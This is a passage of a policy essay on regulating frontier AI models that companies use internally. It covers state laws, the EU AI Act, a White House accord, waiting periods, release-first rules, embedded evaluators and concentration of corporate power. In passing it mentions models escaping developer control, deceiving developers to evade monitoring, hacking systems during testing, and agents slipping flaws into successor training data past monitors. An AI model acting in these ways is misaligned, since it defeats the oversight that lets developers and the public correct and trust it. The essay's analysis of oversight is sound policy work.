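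California nearly adopted a more open system. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) describes the bill as of August 2025, when it still had a clause on publishing assessments of internal use. The law the governor signed a month later keeps summaries of those assessments confidential. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in about 15 minutes. A list of amendments from the California Assembly records the cut.

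Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. They will be more useful for private models if auditors can see the models and the records of their use, rather than only the company's paperwork.

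### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use," which Kwon and Casper interpret as including internal deployment. The Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper doubt that a developer could use this exemption for a model that speeds up work on its next commercial product.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply to internal models because they cover models that a company places on the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, partly addresses this by treating a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, it adds that models with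 systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, should always meet their obligations. A private frontier model therefore probably falls under the Act, but its developer would have grounds to dispute this.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act is voluntary, and companies sign it to show how they comply. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when the model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

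### Gaps in the current laws

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of all these rules into three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensively," so it is uncertain whether ten researchers testing a model for a week counts as extensive use, or whether that changes once they rely on it for daily work.

SB 53's definition of a frontier model adds another uncertainty, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Based on Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 appear to fall short of that. Anthropic remains a frontier developer as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold, but the clauses on internal use could fail to cover an efficient private research model trained with less compute.

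The next gap is that assessments happen at fixed points while internal models keep changing. Engineers might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's code and connecting it to other systems. Under both state laws and the European code, the company largely decides which changes are big enough to require an updated assessment. A hundred small changes could therefore produce a different model without requiring an update. A summary every three months is also slow in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

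The last gap is that regulators depend on the company for information. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state's law gives officials a way to check them. A federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know that these existed. The bill's penalty for skipping the evaluation, a ban on releasing the model, would also be weak against a developer that doesn't plan to release it.

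### Concentrated power as a harm

Even if companies complied perfectly, officials would learn little about the danger that a company becomes too powerful. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

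A developer that used a private model to outmaneuver its competitors, lobby a legislature or advise a president on keeping power would cause none of these harms. Lawmakers also excluded falls in a company's share value from property damage, so ruining a competitor wouldn't count either. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

Because of the phrase about human oversight, the definition could cover an attack in which an internal model hacks a competitor on its own initiative, but might not cover the same attack if an executive ordered it and supervised it closely. The supervised attack would still be a crime under ordinary computer law. The list of critical safety incidents in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* has the same emphasis. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be a reportable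 incident, but the list doesn't include a model that helps the developer's chief executive deceive other people.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include serious effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. A regulator could argue that one company's dominance over public life is such an effect. But the code of practice lists four specific risks that every signatory must examine: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is one way a company might gain influence, but buying up an industry or making a government dependent on the company doesn't fit any of the four.

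Liability law wouldn't fill this gap. Amodei thinks companies should remain responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow every AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability alone isn't enough. A lawsuit needs someone who has been injured, and there may be no such person while power is still building up inside a company.

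### The White House accord

The federal government has so far favored promises over binding rules. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for all of this.

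Because the accord mentions training, a developer can't avoid the first layer by never releasing a model. The accord also covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models did this during testing. The other risks it names are cyber, biological and chemical, so it too omits the risk from a company's own power.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms the same way. The board committee is the weakest layer at a company like Meta, where one person has the most say over who sits on the board. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, which could make it harder for them to oppose such a law.

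### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block internal training, internal use or commercial release if it found the risk to the public unacceptable.

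The most novel part is a required waiting period before a newly trained model may help develop its successor. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, though an agency could extend it substantially. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next with no human involvement or understanding.

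Researchers would keep working during the wait, but with an older model. Suppose the new model would let them work at speed *s*₂, the best model they may use gives them speed *s*₁, and the wait lasts *w* days. Once they get the new model, they need

*w*(1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

more days to reach the point where they would have been without the wait. If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as unaided people and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 60-day wait costs only six days. If the speeds are 4 and 8, it costs 30. The rule is therefore mild when models improve gradually and stricter when they leap ahead, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod." The cost of one wait can never exceed the wait itself, though a developer that trains many models pays it many times.

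Two forecasts estimate the total delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the view of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. The project's model predicts that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's latest model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They explain that research would continue during the wait with a model only slightly behind the newest one.

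The agreement between the two is unsurprising because both use the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI will take off, and a skeptic like Erdil would reject much of that model. Lifland also assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement, but a company could release a series of modest updates to its own staff and call none of them significantly better. The chart of Anthropic's models already includes pairs of snapshots less than two index points apart.

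The wait would reduce concentration indirectly. If it applied to all developers, the leader would stay the same number of months ahead, but everyone would progress more slowly, so the gap in ability would be smaller. The leader could still use the new model on the first day to plan acquisitions, write propaganda or find weaknesses in other companies' software, because the wait covers only work that improves future models.

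### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the policy came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that it may be extended.

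According to Constantin, the company also moved the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called the postponement "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. These views are compatible because the delay may cost Anthropic sales, but its researchers will keep working, and the training run will start in January with whatever they have discovered in the meantime. If Anthropic applied the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, the same model predicts a delay of about two weeks in automating AI research and four weeks in automating white-collar work.

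But Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that catch misuse (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Internal research can start after two weeks, while customers must wait until the classifiers are ready. Each step may be sensible by itself, but together they widen the gap between what Anthropic's staff can use and what everyone else can.

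### Release before research

Patel would start the waiting period at release, so no model could help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. A company could spend as long as it liked on safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. A week earlier, Brinton had suggested a simpler rule, that developers use only publicly released models for their research.

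The table shows how much these rules differ by giving the first day on which Anthropic's researchers could have used Claude Mythos Preview to develop later models under each rule. It counts Amodei's wait from the day staff got the model, because the date when training ended isn't public. Like Patel, it treats the release of Claude Fable 5 as the public release.

| Rule | First day of research use in 2026 |
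|---|---|
| No rule | February 24 |
| Anthropic's current wait of 14 days | March 10 |
| Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | April 25 to May 25 |
| Brinton's public release | June 9 |
| Patel's 90 days after public release | September 7 |

Anthropic would surely have released the model sooner under the last two rules, so the actual differences would have been smaller. But OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by September 7, so Patel's rule would have been ruinous for Anthropic if it hadn't also applied to OpenAI. That is why Patel wants to impose it on the whole industry.

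A release-first rule would reduce exclusive access more than any of the other proposals. Competitors, journalists and opposition parties would have the model for three months before its developer could use it to speed up research. They would know what it could do and could use it to plan against the leader. Patel also expects that the public would get earlier warning and that there would be more chances to find flaws in a model before it is used to develop the next one.

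The rule would leave two private advantages in place. If the public version refuses to do AI research, the developer would still have a better research tool than anyone else after the 90 days. And an executive could use a private model for strategy or hacking from the start, because Patel and Brinton's rule restricts only its use in AI development. To stop that, a legislature would have to extend the rule to all internal work except testing.

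### The objection from misuse

Some people inside the companies believe their best models are already too dangerous to release. Patel responds that such a model is even more dangerous when it builds its own successor, and that before a company can trust it to do so, the company has to solve all the problems it would have to solve before release, and others too. For example, if monitors can't catch a model helping a customer with a bioweapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of agents slipping flaws into the next model's training data.

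This argument works well for monitoring but less well for users. If one person in a million wants to build a weapon, a company with 5,000 employees will probably never hire one, but a chatbot with a billion users will have about a thousand. Stopping determined criminals who try thousands of phrasings requires somewhat different safeguards from stopping a disloyal model among well-meaning staff, and a company could be further along with the second problem.

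A release-first rule would also encourage companies to rush. A company couldn't use its best model for research while it was still working on filters, and rivals might take less care with theirs. Requiring an outside test before release would limit this, but it would give the tester control over when research could start. Regulators would also need to define public release in a way that excluded token products, such as one that was extremely expensive or accepted only a few hundred customers.

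Patel's rule slows companies down by making them be more open, so it may appeal to people who dislike secrecy for other reasons. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and more consolidated. Someone who holds that view could still welcome the rule.

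### Evaluators inside the company

All of these limits depend on knowing what a model was used for, which a log of chip-hours doesn't show. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in the training code is improving the next model. A request to test that code for security flaws could look almost identical, but may not improve the next model. Kwon and Casper consider a cruder limit on the total computing that a model may use before it meets safety requirements. This would be easier to check, but might stop harmless work and miss a small amount of dangerous work.

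Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer. These outside assessors would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and confirm that it follows them. Amodei wants Congress to require them at every frontier company, and Anthropic has started working with some. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar at American nuclear plants, where its on-site inspectors can see monitoring data in real time.

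An evaluator could read the instructions that researchers give a model during a waiting period and compare the company's private risk assessment with the version it publishes. This would close much of the information gap. It would affect concentration only if the evaluator's job included asking who uses the model and for what. Amodei describes the job as covering safety practices and risk controls, so an evaluator might not think it proper to ask about a lobbying plan.

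Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing has outpaced the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. If an evaluator reports only that the risk looks acceptable, the public has to trust a judgment it can't examine. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic show how much a company may want to remove. A waiting period is easier to audit than a general claim of safety because the evaluator only has to establish whether staff used a particular model for certain work before a set date.

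Evaluators who stay at the company's invitation also have a reason to soften their criticism. A law could fix this by giving them a right to stay, letting someone other than the company choose and pay them, and allowing them to report violations to the government without the company's permission.

### Usage policies and shared access

In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed internal usage policies, written rules on which employees and which other AI systems may use an advanced model, for what purposes and under what conditions. An oversight board within the company would approve the policies, and a technical team would apply them day to day. A policy could, for example, bar anyone from using a helpful-only model for political strategy, or require two people to approve any unmonitored use.

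This policy is the only proposal here aimed directly at an executive who wants a private model for personal ends. It costs little, and a company could adopt it immediately. But the company writes the rules and appoints the people who enforce them, so the policy would work better against an ambitious vice president than against the founders. A law could require the policy, make the company keep logs that employees can't edit, and give evaluators access to those logs.

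Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers who have written with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought want developers to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups outside the company, so that no small group has sole access to them. These might include safety researchers, different branches of government and other companies. A court or legislature that could use the same AI for strategic advice as the executive branch would have a better chance of noticing a plot and responding to it. Shared access also avoids the main danger of public release, because a developer can check who the users are and withhold help with weapons.

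The weak point of a rule that gives outside organizations access to a company's internal models is the choice of recipients. A developer can favor its friends, and a president may leave out the opposition. A list fixed in law would be better, though it would still give the chosen organizations an advantage over everyone else. Access would also have to be good enough to use, because a legislative committee with a slow connection and a small budget won't keep up with a company that can run 10,000 copies of the same model.

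### Foreign competitors

American rules don't bind Chinese developers. Raschka put China's lag in released models at 93 days in early December, while Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that a waiting period in the United States alone would use up the American lead before superintelligence arrived.

That comparison is too pessimistic, because the leaders' private models are further ahead than their public ones, Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and slower American progress would give them less to copy. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also supports three chip bills that would restrain China by other means. Brinton expects the United States to keep its lead under the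 release rule.

Amodei regards a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He welcomes the waiting period and the embedded evaluators but believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far more than the short lead over China allows. American companies would resume only if negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

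Lifland also wants caps on the computing power a company may use for AI research, and thinks Amodei underrates them. A cap would slow research even if a company had only old models, and would be harder to avoid than a rule about which version of a model an engineer may use. But the chips that serve customers can also do research, so inspectors would need to be able to distinguish the two uses. A cap set at the same level for every company could also limit concentration, because a company with ten times as many chips as its rivals could no longer use all of them to speed up its research.

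### The power of the overseers

Every strong version of these rules lets some official stop a company from using its own model. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk is so immature, but would still rather the government make them than the companies, which are judging their own activities.

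Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a reason for caution about licensing internal work. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company, even without the government having such a licensing power. An administration that had it could delay a company it disliked, or approve a model quickly in return for private access to it. SB 53 and RAISE exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so that access would not count as a catastrophic risk under either law.

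Rules with fixed terms leave less room for this sort of abuse. A 90-day wait after release applies to the president's friends and enemies alike, whereas the use of a power to block any model that presents an unacceptable risk depends on who is deciding. Discretion to extend a waiting period falls somewhere in between. Letting states pass stricter laws, as Amodei and Mowshowitz both favor, would also keep one federal agency from being the only overseer, even if companies would find it a nuisance.

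### Comparison with separation

The table sets these measures beside structural separation for a developer that rents its computers and owns no other business in the AI stack.

| Measure | What it acts on | Effect on the developer's private model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Ownership | None on its use |
| SB 53, RAISE and the EU code | Disclosure | The developer assesses some risks and reports to officials |
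| Independent audits and embedded evaluators | Disclosure | Outsiders can check the developer's account |
| Waiting period | Use | It can't help build a successor for a fixed time |
| Cap on research computing | Use | It can do only a limited amount of research |
| Internal usage policy | Use, and access among staff | Fewer people can use it, for fewer purposes |
| Release-first rule | Access for the public, and use in research | The public must have it before it can help build a successor |
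| Shared access | Access for selected outsiders | The developer is no longer its only user |

The measures below the first row don't depend on who owns the data center, so Google would have to follow them before and after a breakup. Disclosure is the easiest to pass and is already partly law, but it leaves the developer free to keep using the model internally. Limits on use can slow the feedback loop without giving anyone else the model. Wider access takes away the developer's exclusive advantage but may help criminals and foreign rivals.

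Antimonopoly law could still make a release rule work better. A non-discrimination duty only works if the model has customers, which a release rule would create. But a release rule by itself would let the developer turn away a competitor, as Anthropic did with Windsurf. Under both rules, the developer would have to release the model before using it for research and then sell it to rivals on the same terms as to everyone else, subject to any exceptions lawmakers made for dangerous uses.
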